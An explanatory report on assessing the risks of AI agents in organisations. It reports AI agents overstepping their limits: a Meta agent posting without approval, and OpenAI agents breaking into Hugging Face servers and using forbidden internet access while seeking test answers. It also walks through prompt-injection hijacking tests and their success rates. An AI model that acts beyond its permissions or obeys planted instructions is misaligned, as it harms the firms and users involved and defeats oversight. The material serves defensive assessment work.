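In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, and the answer contained errors. After another employee acted on it, engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to view for almost two hours. Landymore describes the incident in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, drawing on reporting by The Information and The Verge.

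Meta graded the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale, and told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". Landymore doesn't say how anyone noticed the exposure, but if it ended because someone discovered it, the discovery took less than two hours.

The agent contributed to the incident through its permission to post on a forum, which most assessors would rate as harmless. It never touched the data or the settings that protected the data. Meta's spokesperson stressed this and blamed the engineer who had followed the advice without further checks. That is partly fair, because a colleague could have posted the same wrong answer, and requiring a second person to approve changes to data access might have stopped the mistake in either case. But posting the answer was itself an action, and the engineer using the agent had not approved it.

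To catch this beforehand, an assessor would have had to identify who read the agent's output and what those people had permission to do. The output was already labeled as written by a bot, and the employee who acted on the advice knew about the label.

At the invented firm, an agent's error could get past the $10,000 limit in the same way. Suppose the agent misreads a contract and tells the finance manager that a $40,000 invoice is due. The manager trusts the summary and approves the payment. The log then records a human decision, and the agent never used its own payment rights.

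### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for public use. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the agents were looking for answers to the test. Some of the credentials they used were valid ones that other people had left exposed online.

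Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- **Late May:** A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of internet access that the rules forbid.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.
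- **4 to 8 July:** The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the service and resumes its evaluations.
- **11 July:** Agents gain control of Hugging Face production servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system but does not know which model is behind it. OpenAI gets in touch to ask whether the attack affects OpenAI too.
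- **19 July:** An alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to investigate.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion.
- **21 July:** OpenAI says so publicly.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection almost by chance. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in OpenAI's investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruder had used them.

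Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, the source, did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort security signals. It dates the detection to the same week as the disclosure, which puts it within five days of the first compromised servers. The company's follow-up report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), says the agents were inside for roughly two and a half days, in a passage that skybrian quotes on the forum Tildes. Identifying the source took nine days from 11 July. By then, about eight weeks had passed since OpenAI's staff first saw agents breaking the rules.

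Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and saw no sign of tampering with public models. Axios, citing OpenAI's technical report, reported that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Conventional monitoring is better suited to detecting this kind of event than the forged invoice, because the agents were in systems they had no permission to access. Inside OpenAI, the signals were probably harder to interpret, because models in a hacking test are expected to do alarming things. That may be why the evaluation continued after the June alert. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

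An assessment could have found one of the causes in advance. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks before the evaluation and asked what a very persistent model would do with a problem that might have no permitted solution.

### From incidents to likelihood

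These cases help an assessor write realistic scenarios but are much less useful for estimating likelihood. EchoLeak showed that an attack could get through several safeguards in a major product, but it provides almost no evidence of how often criminals attempt such attacks. The two deletions show that destructive mistakes recur, but not how often.

Public reports are also a skewed sample of incidents. EchoLeak became public because a security company published its research, the Replit incident because Lemkin posted about it on social media, and the Meta case because reporters obtained internal messages and an incident report. A manufacturer that loses $8,400 to a forged email has little reason to tell anyone. One disclosure can also prompt others. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during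 testing.

Early accounts of incidents also change. In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. A week later, the company added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The missed June alert became public in late August.

Incident databases have these problems too, along with some of their own. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists the Replit deletion as Incident 1152 and the Hugging Face intrusion, a year later, as Incident 1604. If the numbers run in order, the database gained about 450 entries in that year. But those entries cover AI of every kind, and one entry can include many cases. Editors group similar cases as "variants" under the first one reported, and one entry about OpenAI agents that posted users' images on outside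 websites covers 53 instances.

The OECD's monitor collects cases automatically from the news, and an AI system writes the summaries. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) records "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. The monitor's entry on the Claude Code deletion may also be inaccurate.

Even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many agents are in use. Suppose a database held 20 serious agent incidents for one year. That would be one incident for every 500 agents if 10,000 were in use, and one for every 500,000 if 10 million were. If only one incident in 100 became public, the true rates would be 100 times higher. Allowing for both unknowns, the plausible range would run from one incident for every five agents to one for every 500,000, which is too wide to show whether agents should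 be switched off immediately or the risk can be ignored.

Surveys avoid some of these difficulties because they can include companies that would never publish an incident. The security vendor Trellix polled 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and 95% of them linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the previous 12 months (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*).

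The survey's 95% would be about 570 companies with at least one incident each, more than the AI Incident Database added worldwide in a year. The survey and the database must be counting very different things. As Pogorelec points out, the 95% includes any linked incident, however minor. Only 78% of respondents include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk, so they did not all use the same definition. And 63% said they lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools, so their answers must be partly guesswork. Trellix also sells security products and benefits if the problem looks large.

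Respondents at companies that had insider incidents attributed an average of 28% of them to AI or autonomous systems and the other 72% to people, mostly through carelessness. These shares don't show whether an agent is riskier than an employee, because that also depends on how many of each a company has. At a company with 1,000 employees, a 28% share would make each agent almost eight times as likely as each employee to cause an incident if there were 50 agents, but only about a thirteenth as likely if there were 5,000.

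Respondents also said that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours. That figure covers only detected incidents, and fraud hidden among routine payments is the kind it is most likely to miss.

To calculate a failure rate, an assessor needs the number of attempts as well as the number of failures. Hijacking tests and tests of unattacked behaviour provide both, though under artificial conditions. The invented firm also knows from its own records how many invoices its agent has handled, and it can estimate how many went wrong by having a clerk check a random sample against the contracts and the suppliers' real bank details.

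## Mapping what an agent can reach and how harm could follow

An assessment of the procurement agent starts with a list of everything it can reach, including the accounts it acts under and their credentials, its tools and the data behind them, its memory, and any other agents that it calls or that act on what it writes. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes each permission by its tool, operation, resource and scope. Under this scheme, "email, read" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether the agent can read one supplier mailbox or all of the firm's mail. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

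### The access inventory

Four marks are enough for the operation: read, write, send and spend. It also helps to note who else can change each resource or relies on it. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose something similar for software, with labels on every tool for what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. The procurement agent has one account, with credentials for six resources:

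| Resource | Marks | What the permission covers | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier mailbox | Read, send | All supplier email, and replies from the firm's address | Anyone who knows the address can write to it |
| Contract store | Read | Every supplier's contract, including confidential prices | Legal staff add contracts |
| Vendor records | Read, write | Bank details, phone numbers, delivery dates | The payment system, a clerk and a stock-control agent rely on them |
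| Payment system | Spend | Up to $10,000 per payment, to the account on file | The finance manager approves larger payments |
| Memory | Read, write | Notes on invoices and suppliers | Nobody reviews the notes |
| Currency converter | Send | Invoice amounts in foreign currencies | An outside company maintains it, and it runs with the agent's payment rights |

The last row already contains a problem, since a program that multiplies two numbers does not need to make payments. The firm can fix that in a few minutes.

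The assessor should take these entries from the systems that grant the access, such as the payment system's list of users. A design document records the intended access, and the agent's own account of its permissions may be wrong. The joint guidance also recommends that the organisation keep a registry of agents and their keys and regularly compare it with the agents actually running.

### Outcomes that no single permission allows

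The table contains nine permissions, which form 36 pairs. An assessor can review the pairs in an afternoon by asking who or what later acts on each thing the agent writes, and who can put text into each thing it reads.

An agent that can both edit vendors' bank details and make payments can send money to anyone who has a bank account, because the payment system pays whatever account is on file. Permission to edit bank details does not by itself let the agent send money, and permission to make payments alone limits it to accounts already on file.

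The $10,000 limit does not contain this, because the larger payments that the finance manager approves also go to the account in the vendor record.

The clerk's phone call to the supplier is meant to catch a false bank account, but the clerk takes the number from the vendor record, which the agent can edit. A fraudster could write to say that the supplier's accounts office has a new number, wait a week, and then send new bank details. The clerk would phone the fraudster, who would confirm them. Someone reviewing the permissions one at a time would probably miss this, because updating a phone number looks like one of the agent's most harmless actions.

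Because the agent has a memory, a false statement in an April email can influence a payment in June. So the assessor has to treat every incoming email as a possible influence on every later payment.

An agent can also expose sensitive information through a series of calls that are each authorised. *ChainCaps* (2026) describes such a case, in which an agent preparing an executive summary ends up putting internal salary data into an outbound message.

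*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) defines an agent's "effective authority" as the set of operations on resources that it can cause the deployment to perform at a given time, directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach. A risk assessment should use a broader concept, effective reach, which also includes the actions people take based on what the agent writes, as the employee at Meta did.

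### Reach through other agents

The procurement agent can't order parts, but it records delivery dates, which the stock-control agent reads to reorder whatever is about to run out. Suppose a dishonest supplier emails that a shipment of pump seals will be six weeks late. The procurement agent updates the date, the stock-control agent orders more seals from the same supplier, and the supplier sends a second invoice. The procurement agent finds that this invoice matches the contract and pays it. The two agents have bought $8,400 of seals that the firm did not need, even though the email contained no hidden instructions.

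*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a systematic way to find such links. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to a resource that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that their combined permissions span enough of the organisation. Messages create arrows in both directions, because an agent that only receives tasks can still influence the sender through its replies. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes the actions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

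The span calculation uses a tree of the organisation. A pair of different resources scores 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. The score is 0.5 if that unit is the whole firm (D = 0) and 0.125 if it is a single department (D = 1). A multiplier between 1 and 2 raises the score for sensitive resources. For a link through a shared resource, the calculation pairs each resource the first agent can write with each resource the second can read, takes the highest score, and keeps the arrow if that score reaches a threshold set by the firm. Vendor records in the finance department and stock levels in the warehouse would score at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.3 would keep the arrow between these two agents.

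The multipliers and threshold are policy choices. Parisel supports the method with an illustrative example rather than a trial, and an arrow shows only that influence is possible. The method is still useful for a firm with dozens of agents, where nobody could follow all the links by hand.

Parisel also points out that an agent may control access to data it cannot read. If the firm let an agent approve requests to open the contract store, that agent could expose every price even if it had no permission to view the contracts.

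### How reach outgrows what was approved

Even an accurate map of what an agent can reach goes out of date. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine*, classify 37 risks at the intersection of AI systems and the management of accounts and credentials. Several involve access that grows without anyone deciding to expand it.

An agent can accumulate privileges across systems without anyone approving the combined access, even though someone approved each grant. A tenth permission for the procurement agent would create nine new pairs of permissions, and a reviewer who considers only the new permission would check none of them.

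Data can accumulate in the same way. The procurement agent can combine contract prices with invoices and delivery dates to work out what the firm's products cost to make and how many it plans to build. The firm may keep those figures from most of its staff, yet they aren't listed in the inventory of permissions.

Other risks in the taxonomy come from neglect. Developers request broad access to get a prototype working and never narrow it. An agent's account stays active after its project ends. Regular access reviews may skip agents because the reviews depend on managers and employees confirming which access they still need.

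Kurtz and Krawiecka cite vendor research in which one in 20 machine identities on Amazon's cloud had full administrator privileges. That figure covers all kinds of automated accounts, so it doesn't give the rate for AI agents. They acknowledge that their severity ratings are structured expert judgement. Some of their examples are also a stretch, such as attributing the losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage to "a single ungoverned automated agent" when the cause was a faulty update to security software. The taxonomy is a good list of places to look, but it doesn't show which of these problems the firm has.

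Yu and colleagues measure one part of this growth by adding up the number of permissions that an agent holds but doesn't need at each step of a task. The procurement agent handles a routine invoice in six steps: it reads the email, the contract and the vendor record, then pays, saves a note and sends a confirmation. Each step needs one permission, but the agent holds nine throughout, so eight are unneeded at each step and the total is 6 × 8 = 48. If the agent held only the six permissions that the job uses, the total would be 6 × 5 = 30. If it received each permission when first needed but kept it afterwards, the total would be 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. If each permission instead expired after its step, the total would be zero.

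Across 12 constructed workflows, Yu and colleagues found averages of about 117 for full access, 26 for access limited to the task, 13 for access granted when needed, and zero for access that expired after each step. These figures follow almost directly from the definitions, so a small test with a real model is more informative. In a simulated email task, Qwen2 7B sent an approved message and then encountered a planted instruction to send another to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine runs in which the sending permission was still active, and in none of the three in which it had expired. The agent completed its legitimate task in every run.

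That result comes from one workflow and one small model. The expiring permissions also relied on an answer key that listed what each step would need, which a firm with a flexible agent does not have.

### What permission systems can enforce

Once the firm has a map, it will want to remove any access the agent doesn't need, but a task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that this can happen even for a fixed task done in a fixed way, because of how vendors divide up their permissions. Suppose the contract store offers one permission to read everything in the procurement folder and another to read only the price field, but in every folder. Either would let the agent check an invoice, and neither includes the other. The firm has to decide which exposure it minds less, and an assessor who reads "least privilege applied"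 should ask how the firm chose.

Letting a model decide an agent's permissions is risky. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites an experiment in which frontier models had to infer the permissions for a task. They omitted some that the task needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive.

The usual tools for managing access also suit agents poorly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that roles, the standard way to bundle permissions, are too coarse for decisions about individual calls. Rules based on relationships, such as who owns a file, are finer but still can't express whether a series of steps stays within an approved purpose.

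*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Twelve tried to spare users effort, for example by accepting rules in plain English or predicting them from the request. Eleven expressed the rules in a formal language, and 12 enforced them deterministically. No system fully achieved all three. Of the 12 that tried to spare users effort, five enforced the rules deterministically and two others expressed them in a formal language.

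Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Users generally had to choose between frequent approval prompts and an AI reviewer whose rules they could barely see or change. In ChatGPT's agent mode, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser. The commercial products let users revise their choices later, which few of the research proposals allow.

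The survey covers permissions that individual users choose, while the invented firm sets its agent's permissions centrally. The firm would still face the same trade-off if it bought an agent off the shelf. Because the products are closed-source, an assessor can see the settings screen but not the rules behind it. The assessor can verify a limit in the firm's own payment system much more easily.

### A quick test for dangerous combinations

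A full map takes time, and many people who connect an agent to their email will never make one. For them, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers the rule of thumb that an agent is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content, and the agent may follow it by fetching the data and sending it out.

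An agent's outward channel is easy to overlook. Data can leave when an image loads from a website, as EchoLeak demonstrated, or when the user clicks a link. Willison lists more than a dozen products that had this type of flaw, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub's connector for agents. Vendors fixed most of them quickly, usually by closing the outward channel. But nobody does this for users who assemble their own tools, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

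The procurement agent fails the test because it reads confidential contracts, reads email from strangers, and writes to suppliers. The rule takes a minute to apply and doesn't require an estimate of how well the model resists attacks, which is a strength because those estimates are so uncertain.

But Willison framed it around data theft, so it misses cases like the forged bank details, which cost the firm money without exposing any secrets. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* covers such cases by widening the third property to changing state or communicating externally, and the second to include sensitive systems. Meta wants agents to have no more than two of the three properties within a session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

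The invented firm could try to comply by splitting the work. One agent would read email and fill in a form with an invoice number, an amount and a supplier name, and a second would check the form against the contract and pay. The second agent would never see the email, but it would still act on values a stranger supplied. The split therefore works only if ordinary code restricts what the form can contain.

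mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's commentary, raises two practical objections. An inbox holds private messages and spam together, so a single tool can supply both private data and untrusted content, and it is hard to separate them. It is also unclear whether an agent's own memory counts as state. For the procurement agent it should count, because a note saved in one session can carry an attacker's instruction into the next, and a limit that applies per session would not stop it.

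Passing the test rules out one important route to harm but leaves others open, because neither version of the rule covers harm without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent whose user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's coworkers, mentioning the reason. There was also no attacker when the Replit agent deleted a live database.

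### Threat catalogues

Many security teams use a published list of threats to work out how harm could follow from what the map shows. OWASP, a nonprofit that produces free guidance on software security, publishes one called the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Giskard (2025) names all ten entries, which include "Agent Goal Hijack", "Memory & Context Poisoning", "Cascading Failures" and "Rogue Agents". An assessor checks whether each one could happen on the map. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes goal hijack as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decisions, and the supplier mailbox is the obvious place where that could happen.

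MITRE ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, follows the stages of an attack instead. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) lists 12 of its tactics, beginning with reconnaissance and initial access and ending with exfiltration and impact. This order suits an intruder who breaks in and works towards a target better than it suits the phone number fraud, where the fraudster never needs unauthorised access or higher privileges.

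MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the surrounding network of agents, and the assessor looks for threats within and between them. It takes more work than a top-ten list but can reveal threats specific to one system.

The joint guidance recommends the OWASP and MITRE material but warns that existing frameworks focus on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP's agentic list partly addresses this gap, but a catalogue can only include problems someone has already thought of. None of the ten OWASP headings would lead an assessor directly to the phone number field, although several fit the fraud once someone has noticed it.

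### Working backwards from the loss

The joint guidance also recommends systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method used in aviation and other high-risk industries. STPA begins with the outcomes an organisation cannot accept and works back to the actions that could cause them. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

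The analyst first sketches who controls what. At the invented firm, the finance manager controls the agent through its instructions and limits, and the agent controls the payment system through its approvals. Information flows back through the vendor records, payment confirmations and the agent's notes. For the approval of one $8,400 invoice, the analysis then goes like this:

1. **Loss.** The firm pays money that it does not owe.
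2. **Hazard.** Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, define a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Here, the vendor record contains an account that the real supplier has not confirmed. The record could stay like that for months without costing anything.
3. **Unsafe action.** The agent approves a payment while the account is unconfirmed.
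4. **Causal scenario.** The vendor record has a field for the account number but none for who confirmed it or how, so the agent treats every number on file as good. A fraudster has already had the phone number changed, and the clerk's call has reached the fraudster.
5. **Constraint.** The payment system must refuse to pay a new account until a person has confirmed it through a phone number that the agent cannot edit.

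At the third step, the analyst considers four ways an action can be unsafe. Approving the payment may be harmful, but withholding it may be too, since an unpaid supplier might stop deliveries. The approval may come at the wrong time, for instance before the goods arrive. The approval may also last too long, as when a monthly payment continues after the contract has ended.

One unsafe action usually has several causal scenarios. The agent might also confuse two suppliers with similar names and save one's account number in the other's record. No fraudster is involved, but the same constraint would stop the payment. STPA's main advantage over a list of attacks is that the assessor can block a harmful outcome without first predicting whether an attack or a mistake will cause it.

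Carlucci and colleagues add a second level of constraints for when the first fails. For example, if money goes to an unconfirmed account, the firm must be able to block further payments to it the same day. That would have limited the loss in the earlier case, where 30 payments to a false account totaled $252,000.

A written constraint has no effect until software enforces it. Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four groups: actions to block, actions that must follow other actions, actions to allow without asking, and actions that need a person's confirmation. The firm might block payments to unconfirmed accounts, require a phone call after every change of bank details, allow payments that match the contract and go to a long-standing account, and ask the finance manager to confirm everything else. A program separate from the agent should apply these rules.

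### Evidence that these methods find real problems

The best evidence for a catalogue-style method comes from a study of AP2, Google's protocol for agents that shop and pay. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used MAESTRO to identify 48 threats, rated eight of them high-risk, then demonstrated all eight in a testbed they built. In one case, a user wanted a camera for no more than $50, and a merchant's misleading terms led the shopping agent to request authority to spend $80. The user approved the request, and every digital signature was valid even though the agent had been misled before anyone signed.

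MAESTRO helped find weaknesses that could be exploited in practice, though this was shown on a testbed because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. Aviv and colleagues also ran an automated analysis based on STRIDE, an older threat-modelling checklist from Microsoft. That analysis fully or partly covered 32 of the 48 threats on the MAESTRO list. Because the comparison is limited to that list, it can't reveal threats that both methods missed.

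*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic work scored highest, with 65.3% coverage. This is weak evidence, because a generative AI model produced the original threats and a single certified professional did the initial review. The paper also states that no framework covers a majority of any one category of threats, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's 65.3% overall.

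Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One of the related methods, which looks for gaps in published plans, produced about 50 findings. For example, the documents named someone with authority to expand an agent's deployment but nobody with authority to shrink it. Tests of the model alone would not reveal this gap. But they had no access to a real company's operations, so some of the gaps may exist only in the published documents. They also expect different analysts to reach different results from the same sources.

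Doshi and colleagues checked their calendar example with a formal model, using software that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a certain length. Without rules, the software quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result is rigorous for the model but assumes that every label is correct, and a real agent may come across an unlabelled document.

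None of these studies had one team assess an agent with a catalogue and another assess the same agent with STPA, so they don't show which method finds more. There is better evidence that catalogues lead to working attacks. The argument that STPA covers harm without an attacker is clearer, but STPA takes more labour. A firm with a few hundred suppliers could reasonably check the whole map against OWASP's list and use STPA only for the two or three actions that could cost it most, such as changing bank details and approving payments.

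Some analysts now use language models to reduce the labour. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and identifies hazards in it, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A firm that uses a model to analyse its map should therefore have someone who knows the payment process check the result.

Neither approach shows how likely the harm is. The assessor now knows that a stranger's email could lead the agent to change a supplier's phone number, but would have to test the agent to learn how often it would do so.

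## Testing whether outsiders can hijack an agent

Testers find out how often an attacker could take over an agent by attacking it themselves in a copy of its working environment, where a successful attack does no harm. Security engineers call this red-teaming. The results depend heavily on who attacked and what counted as a success, so they are less objective than they look.

### How a hijacking test works

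For the invented firm's procurement agent, one test run might go like this:

1. The tester connects the agent to a simulated mailbox, contract store, vendor database and payment system, all full of made-up suppliers. The tools accept the same requests as the real ones, but no money moves.
2. The tester gives the agent a legitimate task, such as processing an $8,400 invoice for pump seals.
3. Somewhere in the material that the agent will read, such as the small print of the invoice, the tester plants an instruction to do something the firm would not want.
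4. When the agent has finished, a program inspects the payment ledger and the vendor records to see whether the attacker got what they wanted. It also checks whether the agent paid the real invoice.
5. The tester restores the simulation to its starting point and begins the next run.

Checking the final state is more reliable than reading the agent's reply. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that some agents often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. A tester who read only the refusal would have counted a hijacking as a successful defence.

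The tester also has to define a successful attack broadly enough to include deception without hidden instructions. The forged email about new bank details, for example, contained only a false statement. A program that checks whether money reached any account the supplier has not confirmed will catch that fraud as well as one caused by a planted instruction.

### Why one measure is not enough

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, define three measures that testers commonly report:

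- Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task.
- Benign utility is the share of runs without an attack in which the agent completes the user's task.

Suppose the firm tries four versions of its agent, each on 200 attacked invoices and 200 clean ones, with these invented results:

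| Version | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: never opens attachments | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| B: stops work when it suspects an attack | 1% | 8% | 95% |
| C: ignores planted instructions and carries on | 2% | 93% | 95% |
| D: pays the real invoice and the attacker | 60% | 94% | 95% |

If the firm looked only at attack success rate, it would choose version A, which pays almost nobody. Benign utility reveals A's failure but rates B as highly as C, even though anyone could stop B by sending it suspicious emails. Version D has the best utility of the four but would be disastrous to use. Its first two figures total more than 100% because an agent can serve both the user and the attacker in the same run.

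### AgentDojo and the NIST experiments

Researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo in 2024, and it became a standard test of this kind. It has four simulated settings (office work, travel, Slack and banking), and each scenario pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one hidden in the data. In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published experiments that used AgentDojo.

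CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to hijacking in AgentDojo tests. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff then worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They built these on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

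The final test used fresh tasks, so the attackers could not have tailored their wording to them. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the workplace. The model was the same throughout, and a tester who stopped after the 11% result would have measured only how well it resisted old attacks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so neither percentage describes a current agent. But a low score against a fixed list of attacks may still mean only that the developer has already dealt with those attacks.

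CAISI also had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and add serious harms the framework had left out, such as running an unknown program, stealing files in bulk, and sending phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with all three. An assessor who buys a ready-made test should therefore check whether it includes the losses the firm fears most.

### A public competition against 13 models

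Anthropic says that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, supported by several AI developers and the British and American government institutes.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The scenarios covered office-style tools, coding and the control of a computer screen. A successful attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. A finance manager who reads only the agent's summary would see no sign of such an action.

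Participants succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

These rates depend heavily on whether they are calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. Participants could experiment freely and submit only their promising attempts, and they made 67,634 submissions. The overall success rate is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

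The attackers had advantages that an outsider writing to the invented firm would lack. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them apply by default, so the results are for models without those filters. But each attack had only one turn to work. Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, so the rates don't cover what someone could achieve over weeks of correspondence with a procurement agent.

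After the competition, researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked on the weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A firm that tests its agent only with attacks collected from weak models could therefore get a reassuring result that is poor evidence of the agent's security.

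An assessor cannot assume that a more capable model is safer. Among 13 models, scores on a test of scientific knowledge correlated only weakly with resistance to hijacking, too weakly to distinguish from chance. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that comparisons like this can help users understand the risks of models they might adopt.

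Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a newer public contest, with large prizes, that targets agents in the form companies deploy. That contest's results should be more useful to a buyer, who will be using the whole product.

### Tests of whole agents in 2026

An agent's scaffolding, which many researchers call a harness, also affects how easily an outsider can hijack the agent, so two benchmarks from 2026 test combinations of scaffolding and model.

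Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AgentS4D*, built 328 cases from 76 office tasks. In each case, hostile content reaches the agent through one of six sources:

- the user's own message
- an uploaded file
- a web page
- a "skill", which is a reusable bundle of instructions and scripts
- stored memory
- an outside tool service

Each case also targets one of nine harms. Six are familiar from ordinary security: data leakage, destructive actions, unauthorised access, privilege escalation, internal reconnaissance and uncontrolled communication with outsiders. The other three are hijacked goals, bypassed compliance rules and lasting contamination of the agent's memory or files.

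Four kinds of scaffolding and five models gave 20 combinations, and each ran every case once. Of the 6,560 runs, 68.0% were unsafe. In 97% of the unsafe runs, the agent still delivered the work the user had asked for, so a manager who judged the procurement agent only by whether suppliers got paid would miss almost all such failures.

The 68% is not comparable with the competition's 0.5% to 8.5%. Zhou and colleagues count a prohibited attempt as unsafe even if it causes no damage, whereas most competition attempts were failed experiments by people looking for a weakness. Some of the cases behind the 68% begin with the user's own message, which is not an outsider's attack in the usual sense. Zhou and colleagues also added no defences. But their attacks were fixed in advance, so a real attacker who could watch and adjust might succeed more often.

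Their most useful result for an assessor is that an attack's success can depend on its route to the agent. One technique for concealing instructions produced unsafe behaviour in 98.7% of relevant runs when the instructions arrived in a skill, and in 46.5% when they arrived through a tool service. If the invented firm tested only the supplier mailbox, it would not know how its agent handles a tampered currency converter.

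DTap, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to refine each attack against an agent running on GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on eight other combinations. They tested attacks by outsiders, attacks by a malicious user (like the buyer who wants to pay a cousin's company) and ordinary tasks:

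| Scaffolding and model | Outsider's attack succeeds | Malicious user succeeds | Ordinary task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
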